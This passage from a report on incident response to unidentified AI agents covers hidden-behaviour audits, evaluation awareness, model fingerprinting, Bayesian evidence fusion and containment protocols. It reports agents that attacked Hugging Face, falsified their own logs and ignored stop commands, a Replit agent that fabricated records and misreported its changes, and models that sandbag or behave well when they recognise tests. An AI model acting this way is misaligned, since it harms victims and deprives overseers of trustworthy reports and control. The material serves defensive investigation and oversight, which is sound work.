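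The wider results are similar. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal methods raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confession, the methods did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues also found, on a different task, that agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only the transcript.

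In the first hours, having the weights is useful mainly because responders can run the model with any prompt format, repeat a replay hundreds of times and avoid a provider's filters. They can inspect the internals later, when they have a specific suspicion to check.

A parent model provides a baseline. If the unknown model flatters users in 30% of conversations and its parent does so in 28%, later training probably did not create the behavior. Without this comparison, investigators could easily mistake normal behavior for a planted tendency, as Bloom's result on self-promotion shows.

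Responders can also compare the two models' internal activity on the same text. In work by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent used such differences to infer the subject of a model's later training significantly more accurately than by prompting alone. The models tested had narrow extra training, which leaves clear traces. A tendency that emerged during long, varied training may be harder to find this way.

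### How much a clean audit rules out

Serious misbehaviour may be rare, so responders will often see none at all. The earlier calculation for repeated failures also works for n clean trials in a row, and it gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour, p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Expected events in 10,000 runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
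| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Bloom's published tests used 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, so finding the behaviour in none of them would still be consistent with a rate of 1%. At that rate, a company that runs an agent 10,000 times could see 100 incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

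The limit also applies only to trials that could have shown the behaviour. If only 20 of Petri's 362 transcripts offered a chance to steal data, the limit for theft is about 14%, compared with 0.8% if all 362 did. Cases the judge misses also raise the limit. If it detects 80% of real cases, 300 apparently clean trials give a limit of 1.25%.

Repeated trials may not be independent. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios almost always brought out a behaviour and others almost never did. Therefore, 300 conversations from three scenarios provide much less information than one conversation from each of 300 scenarios.

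### Evaluation awareness

The calculation also assumes that the system does not recognise the test and change its behaviour. Suppose a system recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Testers would measure a rate of 1%. If they saw no misbehaviour in 300 trials, the system would have failed to recognise only 60 of them as tests, and the upper limit based on those 60 would be 5% instead of 1%.

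Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what models notice without a prompt, provided that they answer honestly. What models say unprompted is a lower bound. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but they may notice just as often. Responders can count the transcripts in which a system mentions a test, but they cannot assume that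 it was unaware in the rest.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, so its test results can be misleading in either direction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often takes undesirable actions in tests because it treats the situation as a puzzle. A test could make such a model look more dangerous than it is.

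Testers can reduce the problem by making audits more realistic. Petri 2.0 includes a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of anything implausible. The classifier and better seeds together led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much these changes reduced awareness that the models did not mention.

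Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured how often an audit passed for real use when compared with a real transcript, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The cheating rate did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic audits had not badly distorted that behaviour.

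Dish, an addition to Petri, runs the model inside its production harness. According to Meridian Labs, the model then gets the same system prompt and tool definitions as in real use. A developer investigating its own agent can do this easily. A victim seldom has the intruder's harness, but it can build scenarios from its own logs, with the real file names, error messages and delays.

### METR's proposal for investigating propensities

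In July 2026, METR made a proposal for investigating serious incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

The proposal covers the nature of the misbehaviour and its causes. METR's own investigation of the July attack answered only some of the questions.

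| Question in the proposal | What investigators need | Covered in the July investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Records and staff interviews | Yes, but not how well the safeguards worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning change? | Full transcripts | Yes |
| Did agents deceive people or work together? | Full transcripts | Yes |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Records of other incidents and of training | No |
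| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The models themselves | No |
| How did training produce the behaviour, and would the planned fixes work? | Training data and the ability to retrain | No |

To find out whether agents would have done something worse, investigators would run the models in similar situations and vary the circumstances. For the July attack, they could give agents solvable tasks, forbid them to contact each other, or offer them a more damaging shortcut. METR could not run any of these tests without the main model.

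Investigators would trace the causes by searching the training data for similar incidents and looking for training runs that rewarded them. They could also remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. This explanation is plausible and testable, but METR could not pursue it within the agreed scope.

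METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. With the right access, responders can replay one decision many times in an afternoon, which is too short to retrain a large model. A developer that shuts down a misbehaving model should therefore keep a secure copy that investigators can run, along with the harness, the prompts and the state of the environment just before the incident.

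## Comparing the methods and combining their results

One method can seldom answer every question about an unidentified system, because each needs different access and goes wrong for different reasons.

| Method | Access needed | Rough time | Question it answers | Main error | What a hostile system or operator could spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reading | Trace-only | Hours for a timeline, days for motives | What the system did, and at least what it can do | Taking a failed attempt as a lack of ability | The logs, with false entries or decoys |
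| Behavioural fingerprinting | Black-box, or a stored exchange for some methods | Minutes to hours | Which known model it answers most like | Naming the closest model on the list when the true one is missing | The answers, by imitating another model or blocking queries |
| Provenance analysis | Weights, black-box or other organisations' records | Minutes for files and weights, hours for answers, a day or more for outside records | What the model was built from, or who ran it | Stopping at the parent model's developer or the owner of a stolen account | File names, answers to known probes, and the accounts it uses |
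| Black-box probing | Black-box | Hours for a rough estimate, a week or more for a full evaluation | What it can do, and how often it misbehaves | Underestimating it through poor elicitation or too few trials | Test results, by sandbagging or behaving well when it recognises a test |

Published accuracy figures seldom allow for the last column, a gap that *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) criticises in fingerprinting research.

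An intruder would find it hard to tamper with every kind of evidence at once. For instance, an agent may be able to falsify its own log, but it usually can't edit its provider's billing records. Responders therefore gain most from combining methods that rely on different people and machines.

### Why identification and probing complement each other

Identifying a model lets responders use what others have already learned about it. Once OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models behind the July intrusion, defenders could consult the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, which OpenAI cites as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. An incident team could need days to measure that capability itself. But the copies of Sol in the attack ran with reduced refusals, so the public version's refusals would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

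Probing works even on a model that nobody outside its developer has seen. The internal model behind most of the July agents had no public evaluation, so outsiders would have found no scores for it even if they had identified it. A team that could query it could still have estimated its abilities by comparing its performance with that of known models on the same tasks.

Each approach can also expose errors in the other. If a fingerprint points to a small open-weight model but the system solves expert-level cyber tasks, the match is probably wrong, or someone has trained the model much further. If the system scores far below the published results for the model it resembles, the testers may have elicited its capabilities poorly, or the system may be sandbagging.

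With black-box access, fingerprinting is a sensible first step because it needs few queries and is useful even if it produces only a shortlist. In the main test by Li and colleagues, AdaptPrint's top five candidates included the correct model 92.1% of the time. They also tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each under six sampling settings. AdaptPrint ranked the parent model first in eight of the 12 cases and in the top five in 11. Responders can use a shortlist to decide which providers to call first and how hard the first questions in a capability test should be.

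### Combining evidence in an invented example

Responders can use Bayes' rule to combine results from different methods. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a company finds an agent in its network. The agent could be running on a derivative of an open-weight model, a known hosted model, or a model that no fingerprint library contains. A fingerprint test on the agent's text matches an open-weight model. Later, a developer reports that the storage account the agent used also appears in the developer's logs from a test of an unreleased model.

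| | Open-weight derivative | Known hosted model | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of this fingerprint match | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the match | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance of this outside record | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability after both | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

For the fingerprint match, the three products are 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. They add up to 0.495, and dividing each by that total gives 0.91, 0.03 and 0.06.

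The match made the derivative look like a safe conclusion, but after the outside record the unlisted model is twice as likely. The reason is that the match was only six times as probable for a derivative as for an unlisted model (0.90 / 0.15), since an unlisted model may answer much like one of its relatives. The record was 30 times as probable for an unlisted model as for a derivative (0.60 / 0.02). The odds of an unlisted model against a derivative are therefore

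(0.20 / 0.50) × (0.15 / 0.90) × (0.60 / 0.02) = 2.

The order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference to this result.

The reversal was possible only because the company had included an unlisted model among its hypotheses. If it had considered only the other two, at the same relative odds, the match would have raised the probability of the derivative to 0.97. The record would then have left that figure unchanged, because it is equally improbable under both hypotheses.

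Forensic scientists often separate the strength of a finding from the conclusion. NIST material on reporting forensic findings quotes a European guideline under which experts should assess the value of their findings without giving an opinion on which hypothesis is true. In an incident, the analyst who ran the fingerprint test could report the likelihoods, and the person leading the response could combine them with everything else known.

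### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. A second fingerprint test that measures the same features of the same text and gets the same match adds no new information. If the company multiplies by the same likelihoods again anyway, the final probabilities become 0.75 for the derivative and 0.25 for the unlisted model, which reverses its conclusion.

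*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case in which the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and each pair of sources has correlation ρ. Then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight answers are worth about 1.8, and no number of answers is worth more than 2. Responders seldom know ρ, so a cautious team can count only the strongest of several closely related results. This discards some information, because a second noisy report from the same source usually adds a little.

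Overlapping tests can still be worth combining. Each of AdaptPrint's three comparisons identified the right model 62–68% of the time on its own, the best pair 75.9%, and all three together 80.6%. Tests of different kinds probably overlap less. For example, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints that use prompts optimised to trigger a particular answer from those that rely on a model's habits of reasoning and knowledge.

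Outside records can share a source too. In the July case, OpenAI found the matching credentials in the storage account that also matched. An unrelated intruder with that account's leaked login could have produced both matches, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent matches.

Responders can also count evidence twice by including it in the prior and then updating on it. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes a framework in which the prior is based only on information separate from the new evidence. If a responder already suspected an open-weight model because of the agent's phrasing, a fingerprint test based on phrasing would partly count the same evidence again.

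Ignoring dependence can also make evidence look too weak. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives an example in which DNA evidence bears on whether a person is of Samoan origin. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for separate genetic markers gives 163, while accounting for the dependence between them gives 302.

Even very strong evidence may be mistaken or planted, and *A defense of Columbo* (2010) points out that this possibility weakens one strong item more than many weak, independent ones. Suppose one record has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and ten independent clues have a ratio of 2 each, for a combined ratio of 1,024. Each item has a 60% chance of appearing if the favoured hypothesis is true. If each also has a 1% chance of being an error or a plant that would appear whether or not the hypothesis is true, the record's ratio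 falls to about 57, while the clues' combined ratio falls to about 870.

### When to stop querying

Every extra query takes time and may alert the operator. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for stopping, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a service runs model A or model B. After each answer, the tester multiplies the running likelihood ratio by how many times more probable that answer is from A than from B. The tester then

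- chooses A if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α
- chooses B if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α)
- sends another query if the ratio is in between.

Here α is the acceptable chance of choosing A when the truth is B, and β is the acceptable chance of choosing B when the truth is A. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, has an exercise that fits this problem. Suppose system A gives a certain answer to two-thirds of queries and system B gives it to one-third. The likelihood ratio of A to B doubles each time the answer appears (a hit) and halves each time it does not (a miss). The test ends when the numbers of hits and misses differ by five, because 2⁵ = 32 is the first power of two above 19, the threshold for 5% error rates. This takes 14 queries on average, and the error rate is about 3%. A test with a fixed number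 of queries needs 23 to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Well-chosen queries can shorten the test much further. *SLICE* (2026) uses prompts that ask for random output, which each language model produces badly in its own way. In a comparison of two models, with 28,000 replies per model for each prompt, each model's most common reply was one the other almost never gave. One such reply could be enough to cross a threshold of 19.

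Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, deal with longer lists of candidates. The tester updates the probability of every candidate after each answer and stops when one reaches 1 − δ, which keeps the chance of a wrong name at or below δ. They also show that a tester can always succeed with no more than

(M − 1) × ⌈(8/η²) ln((M − 1)/δ)⌉

queries, where M is the number of candidates and the brackets mean rounding up. η measures how well the available queries separate the most similar pair of candidates, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (completely). For 27 candidates with η = 1 and δ = 5%, the limit is 1,326 queries. A good adaptive test should usually need far fewer, but the formula shows why long lists of similar models are expensive to search.

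These guarantees assume that the true model is one of the candidates, so they do not solve the open-set problem. Suppose the service in the MIT example runs a third model that gives the telltale answer half the time. The test would name A or B with equal probability, after 25 queries on average. The service may also mix models, and *SLICE* includes a method for estimating what share of queries it sends to a cheaper model. If a test runs much longer than expected, responders should consider whether both hypotheses are wrong. They should also start a new session for each query, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

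Responders can use the same rule to measure behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to an agent's success rate. To decide whether a system misbehaves in 1% or 5% of trials, with both error rates set at 5%, responders could accept 1% if the first 72 trials are clean, or 5% if the system misbehaves twice in the first eight.

### When to disconnect and when to keep testing

A 5% error rate may be too high or needlessly strict, depending on what an error would cost. Medicine has a simple formula for this. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the probability above which a doctor should treat a patient without further tests as

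1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. For an AI system, B is the loss that responders avoid by disconnecting a dangerous system, and H is the cost of disconnecting a harmless one.

The tables below use invented losses, in thousands of dollars. In both, leaving a dangerous system running costs 1,000. Responders could first run a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, and disconnect the system only if the test flags it. If the system is dangerous, the delay adds 100 to the loss even when the test flags it. In the first case, the system is an agent that drafts internal reports and is cheap to disconnect.

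| Action | Loss if dangerous | Loss if harmless | Expected loss at a 10% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test first | 199 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Leave running | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

The responders should disconnect this agent now, even though it is probably harmless. With B = 990 and H = 10, disconnecting it is better than leaving it running if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1%. In the second case, the agent processes customers' orders, so disconnecting it does much more harm.

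| Action | Loss if dangerous | Loss if harmless | Expected loss at a 10% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Test first | 370 | 20 | 55 |
| Leave running | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Testing is worth the delay for the order-processing agent but not for the report-writing agent. *Gather or Act?* (2026), a study of incident response in industrial plants, defines the net value of an observation as the expected loss of the best immediate action minus the expected loss of observing first. The test's net value is 100 − 55 = 45 for the order-processing agent and 10 − 20.8 = −10.8 for the report-writing agent.

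*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds for such decisions. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between them, and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds are about 0.1% and 4.5% for the report-writing agent, and about 3% and 51% for the order-processing agent.

The value of a test also depends on how fast the damage grows. At a 10% chance of danger, testing the order-processing agent stops being worthwhile if the delay would add more than 600 to the loss. Responders may not know how long they have, so *Gather or Act?* treats the deadline as unknown to the defender. It also excludes expired evidence, which is sensible for test results from a service whose model may have changed.

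A more accurate test is not always more useful. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) considers an alarm that restarts a failing agent. At the same accuracy, the alarm worsens results by five points if restarts never work, has no effect if they work 10% of the time, and improves results by 35 points if they work 80% of the time.

Reducing a graded result to yes or no can make testing look less useful than it is. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds that this simplification leads doctors' decision models to recommend too little testing. Responders should therefore keep the fingerprint score itself, since a narrow match and a clear one can justify different actions.

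### Deciding with uncertain probabilities

One objection is that responders cannot supply reliable probabilities. Nobody has recorded enough intrusions by AI agents to know how often the model is unlisted, so a prior of 0.2 may be little more than a guess. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects likelihood ratios based on personal probabilities and argues that practitioners should estimate them from data and report their precision. Fingerprinting tools can partly meet this standard, because testers can count matches on known models, but no such counts exist for an unusual outside record. Even in medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues write, few clinicians use the threshold model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from those they apply in practice.

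The objection is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but responders can often choose an action without one. Suppose team members' estimates of the chance of danger range from 5% to 40%. Under the invented losses, they should all disconnect the report-writing agent and test the order-processing agent, because for each agent the whole range falls on the same side of every threshold.

If the range crosses a threshold, more evidence may be worth waiting for. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) shows that, for agents deciding whether to revise a plan, a diagnosis has value only when both sides of the threshold are possible. High uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify more testing.

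Ranges can also be used for identification. If the prior for an unlisted model is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, and the other two hypotheses keep their proportions, its final probability in the invented example is between 0.29 and 0.84. Any probability in that range justifies calling the developer that reported the matching account, since a call takes little effort. But if a false public accusation would do 19 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, making one requires a probability of at least 0.95, which is above the whole range.

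Responders should vary the losses too, because those are also estimates. If failing to detect a dangerous order-processing agent would cost $100 million instead of $1 million, they should disconnect the agent immediately when there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous.

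## What a credible triage protocol needs

Before an incident, responders need to find hardware, establish contact with the right people at developers and settle who may shut a system down. These steps can take days, whereas comparing the likely losses from each action takes minutes. Several organisations have published guidance on AI incidents, but most of it is written for responders who already know which system they are dealing with.

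### What existing guidance covers

The most practical guide is the *First Hours* playbook, which AI Investigations last reviewed in June 2026. It suits someone who may be working alone at 3 a.m. with no background in machine learning. It lists evidence that would help confirm each of its five hypotheses. For example, planted instructions in material the agent read suggest manipulation, while concealment and persistence after correction suggest that the agent was pursuing an outcome nobody requested. The only details responders have to record about the model itself are its exact name, version and settings. A company can do that for its own agent but not for an intruder's. The playbook also has no tests of what a system can do.

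In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, produced its own guidebook in 2024. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a talk whose slides are on NIST's website, lists nine topics that a response policy should address, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, how to track custody of affected systems, and when to watch a system instead of stopping it. Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. This advice is sound for any incident, but the nine topics don't include identifying an unknown model. The guidance may focus on an organisation's own systems because In-Q-Tel had earlier found that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker.

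*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The researchers found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared criteria for detection, escalation protocols and regular exercises. Their main recommendations are for governments and developers, and don't specify what a victim should test. These gaps are connected because responders can't tell whether an incident has crossed a threshold until they know something about the system.

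SANS drew up nine readiness questions after Hugging Face's debrief for security leaders. A team can answer many of them by timing its response, such as whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, or how long it would take to replace every credential. SANS sells training courses, so it benefits when readers find gaps in their readiness, but the questions correspond to real failures in July. None covers identifying or testing the attacker's model.

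Identifying the system matters partly because it shows responders who else can act. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes measures for developers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group: blocking users, limiting how often they query a model, disabling some features or withdrawing the model. Few or none of these measures work once anyone can download the weights.

### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

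Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. Because killing an agent's process destroys its working memory, AI Investigations ranks four ways to stop an agent, from the least destructive to the most:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials and sessions at the services it uses.
2. Disconnect it from the network.
3. Suspend its process, or pause its virtual machine and save a snapshot.
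4. Kill the process or turn off the machine.

Responders should choose the least destructive option that stops the harm. Revoking the agent's access to accounts, for example, leaves it running with its memory intact. If anyone is in physical danger, responders should put safety before preserving evidence.

Responders cannot rely on asking the agent to stop. In one 2026 case, an agent using the OpenClaw harness kept deleting items from an inbox despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process. Investigators then wanted to know what the harness had removed when it shortened the agent's context, and a saved copy of the live session might have shown them.

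Revoking credentials works only if responders know which ones the agent has, and AI Investigations warns that operators routinely underestimate the access they have granted. Responders should list every account and permission, then check the list against the services' own records. They can also use the list to decide where to look for scheduled tasks or new accounts that the agent left behind.

The victim of an intrusion has fewer options, because the agent usually runs on someone else's machine. The victim can revoke stolen credentials and cut connections, but either step may alert the operator. AI Investigations suggests watching a harmful agent for 60 seconds before acting, if that is safe. Longer observation makes sense only when the agent is confined to decoys or when the information is worth more than the extra damage.

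The playbook then ranks evidence by how quickly it may disappear. Each type can also help to characterise the system.

| Evidence, in order of collection | When it may disappear | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Live session and context window | When the process ends | The agent's instructions, recent reasoning and reading |
| Process memory | When the process ends | Material missing from the saved logs |
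| Agent's local files | When someone cleans up | The harness, tools and standing instructions |
| Model provider's records | Possibly within 30 days | The exact model version, prompts and replies |
| Records of services the agent used | Varies, sometimes quickly | Which actions succeeded |
| Posts, emails and code it published | When someone takes them down | Text for fingerprinting, and clues to its task |
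| Witnesses' memories | Over several days | What people had asked the agent to do |

Responders should hash every file they copy and note who did what and when. On the first day, they should also ask the provider to keep its records longer. Witnesses should write their accounts separately, if possible before they read the agent's output.

AI Investigations advises against asking the agent for its reasons at this stage. Its answer would become part of the record and could influence how people remember events. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit said it had "panicked", wrongly claimed that nobody could reverse its changes, and fabricated records. A responder who believed the agent might not have tried to restore the data.

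### A protocol for the first hour, day and week

The protocol below draws on this guidance and the methods' measured strengths and weaknesses. Nobody has tried it as a whole in an incident, and its time limits are judgements that drills should test.

| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access assumed | Trace-only, plus control of the agent if it is the responder's own | Full logs, with black-box or weight access if the system is a service or a leaked model | Other organisations' records, and the model or a confirmed parent |
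| Tests | Reply timing, traces of a harness or task, hashes of any model files | Timeline, fingerprinting, lineage tests, a short adaptive test and a few tasks relevant to the incident | Repeated long tasks, replays with one change, automated audits |
| Decision served | How to contain the system and what evidence to save first | How widely to search, which developers to call and what to disconnect | When to restore services, whom to warn and whether to name a developer publicly |
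| Assessment expires | After six hours | After 24 hours | After seven days, or sooner if the model or harness changes |

In the first hour, responders should try to establish whether the actor is an AI agent, whether it is their own, and whether the harm is spreading. They can also list the actions they can prove it took. They should not name a model unless they have strong evidence, such as a matching file hash or their own deployment records. If the system is an outside service, they should save a sample of its answers straight away for later comparison.

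On the first day, one person should reconstruct the timeline while another runs the fingerprint tests without knowing which model the first suspects. This reduces the risk of counting the same clue twice. The model may be missing from the reference library, so the team must include that possibility in its hypotheses and should send rare details, such as an internal hostname, to every major developer, not only those whose models matched. A victim with trace-only access will usually have to skip the capability tests unless the evidence points to a parent model it can download.

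By the end of the first week, responders may have enough access to study the system's propensities and goals. If a developer holds the model, its staff or outside assessors may have to run the replays and audits.

Each stage should end with a written assessment that the person in charge can read in a few minutes. The following example is for an invented intruder after one day.

| Part of the assessment | Example |
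|---|---|
| Leading hypotheses, with confidence | Derivative of an open-weight model, 55%. Model missing from the library, 30%. Known hosted model, 15%. |
| Capabilities | It has found and used leaked passwords. It may also be able to find new software flaws, but the team has not tested this. |
| Likely aim | It is probably looking for source code, because it ignored customer records in four of the five places it found them. Confidence is low. |
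| What would change the assessment | A developer finds a matching account, or the agent starts copying customer records. |
| Expiry | 18:00 UTC tomorrow |

An expiry date prevents people from treating an early guess as settled. For a service whose model may change, responders can calculate one. Suppose they are 90% sure which model a service runs, and such services change models at random times, once every 30 days on average. After t days, the chance that the service still runs the model they identified is

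0.9 × e^(−t/30).

If the next decision needs 80% confidence, the assessment expires after 30 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 3.5 days. Responders would then have to compare new answers with the sample they saved. A prediction of what the attacker will do next ages this way because the operator may switch models, but evidence about which model carried out a past attack does not.

The protocol also needs escalation thresholds, which Somani and colleagues found were missing. A team could agree to call in the government if an agent copies itself to an outside machine or keeps acting after responders revoke every credential they know about. Responders can observe both without identifying the model.

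### What to prepare before an incident

Responders who plan to run an unknown agent need an isolated test environment. AISI's July tests led agents to act against real people. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests. OpenAI attributes these cases to the test settings and controls combined with the models' growing capabilities. A team without a specialist to check its test environment should start with question-and-answer tests and simulated tools.

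They also need a model for analysis that no outside provider's filters can block. Such filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis. SANS reports that setting up a model takes weeks, and advises most organisations to rent computing capacity, approve the arrangement in advance, and use a simple harness that works with any model. Renting is cheaper than buying graphics cards, but attack data and live credentials may leave the organisation's own systems. Organisations with very sensitive data therefore have a stronger reason to run the model on their own machines.

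Someone should vet this model first. According to SANS, Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not checked its own fallback model for hidden behaviour. Vetting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since audits often miss hidden behaviour. Using two models from different developers and comparing their answers on a sample of the logs offers some further protection. It also avoids METR's problem of relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. If one model comes under suspicion, the team can repeat the important work with the other.

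Reference libraries for fingerprinting need regular updates, since a limited library was one likely reason for LLMmap's poor results in Li and colleagues' tests. A response team, or an organisation that serves many teams, should record each important new model within days of its release, under several system prompts. It should run its capability tests on these models in the same way, because a score means little without scores from recent models for comparison.

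Responders also need round-the-clock contacts at developers. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took three days after their first contact to connect their investigations. SANS now asks teams whether they know whom to call, and what to request, if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. The contact needs authority to search internal research logs as well as customer accounts, since searching only customer accounts could have missed the July agents. Victims also need alerts that wake someone, and according to SANS, the July alerts had the wrong severity.

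Logs need protection from the agent, since some of the July agents falsified entries in their logs. SANS distinguishes proving that nobody altered the records from finding no sign that anyone did. A team can come closer to proof by sending a copy of each entry to storage that the agent's accounts cannot change, and by regularly publishing a hash of the whole log or depositing the hash elsewhere. Microsoft also points out that privacy settings often limit what AI systems record and how long they keep it. The organisation has to decide before an incident which records are worth the loss of privacy.

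### Who can grant or compel access

A victim can't get access to a developer's model or internal logs through its own preparations. The developer usually decides whether to grant access, though some developers have begun to give outside evaluators better terms.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under the older arrangement. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

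Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted material. Under a similar agreement during an incident, a victim could learn what a developer's model had done but might be unable to check the evidence.

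OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of two of the pilots differ:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception |
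| Access | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw chains of thought |
| Published limits | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work | Transluce may report refused requests, but may not publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

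The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits incident work, because an internal model ran most of the agents in the July attack. Under the same terms, Transluce could give its findings on such a model to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the July problem, since it arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to admit evaluators during development, though Apollo wants to do this work.

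Embedded assessors could save time in an emergency. In July, METR and Redwood began their first visit nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the intrusion. A team already on site would already have passed security checks and learned where the records are. But Transluce can see additional material only if OpenAI approves, and investigating a new incident is outside the pilot's stated purpose. Future agreements should let assessors start investigating a serious incident at once. They could also let assessors check a developer's answer when a victim asks whether the developer's models were involved.

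Authorities can sometimes compel access. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, allows the AI Office to order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data. The Office can also inspect premises, appoint outside experts and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model. They also cover systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

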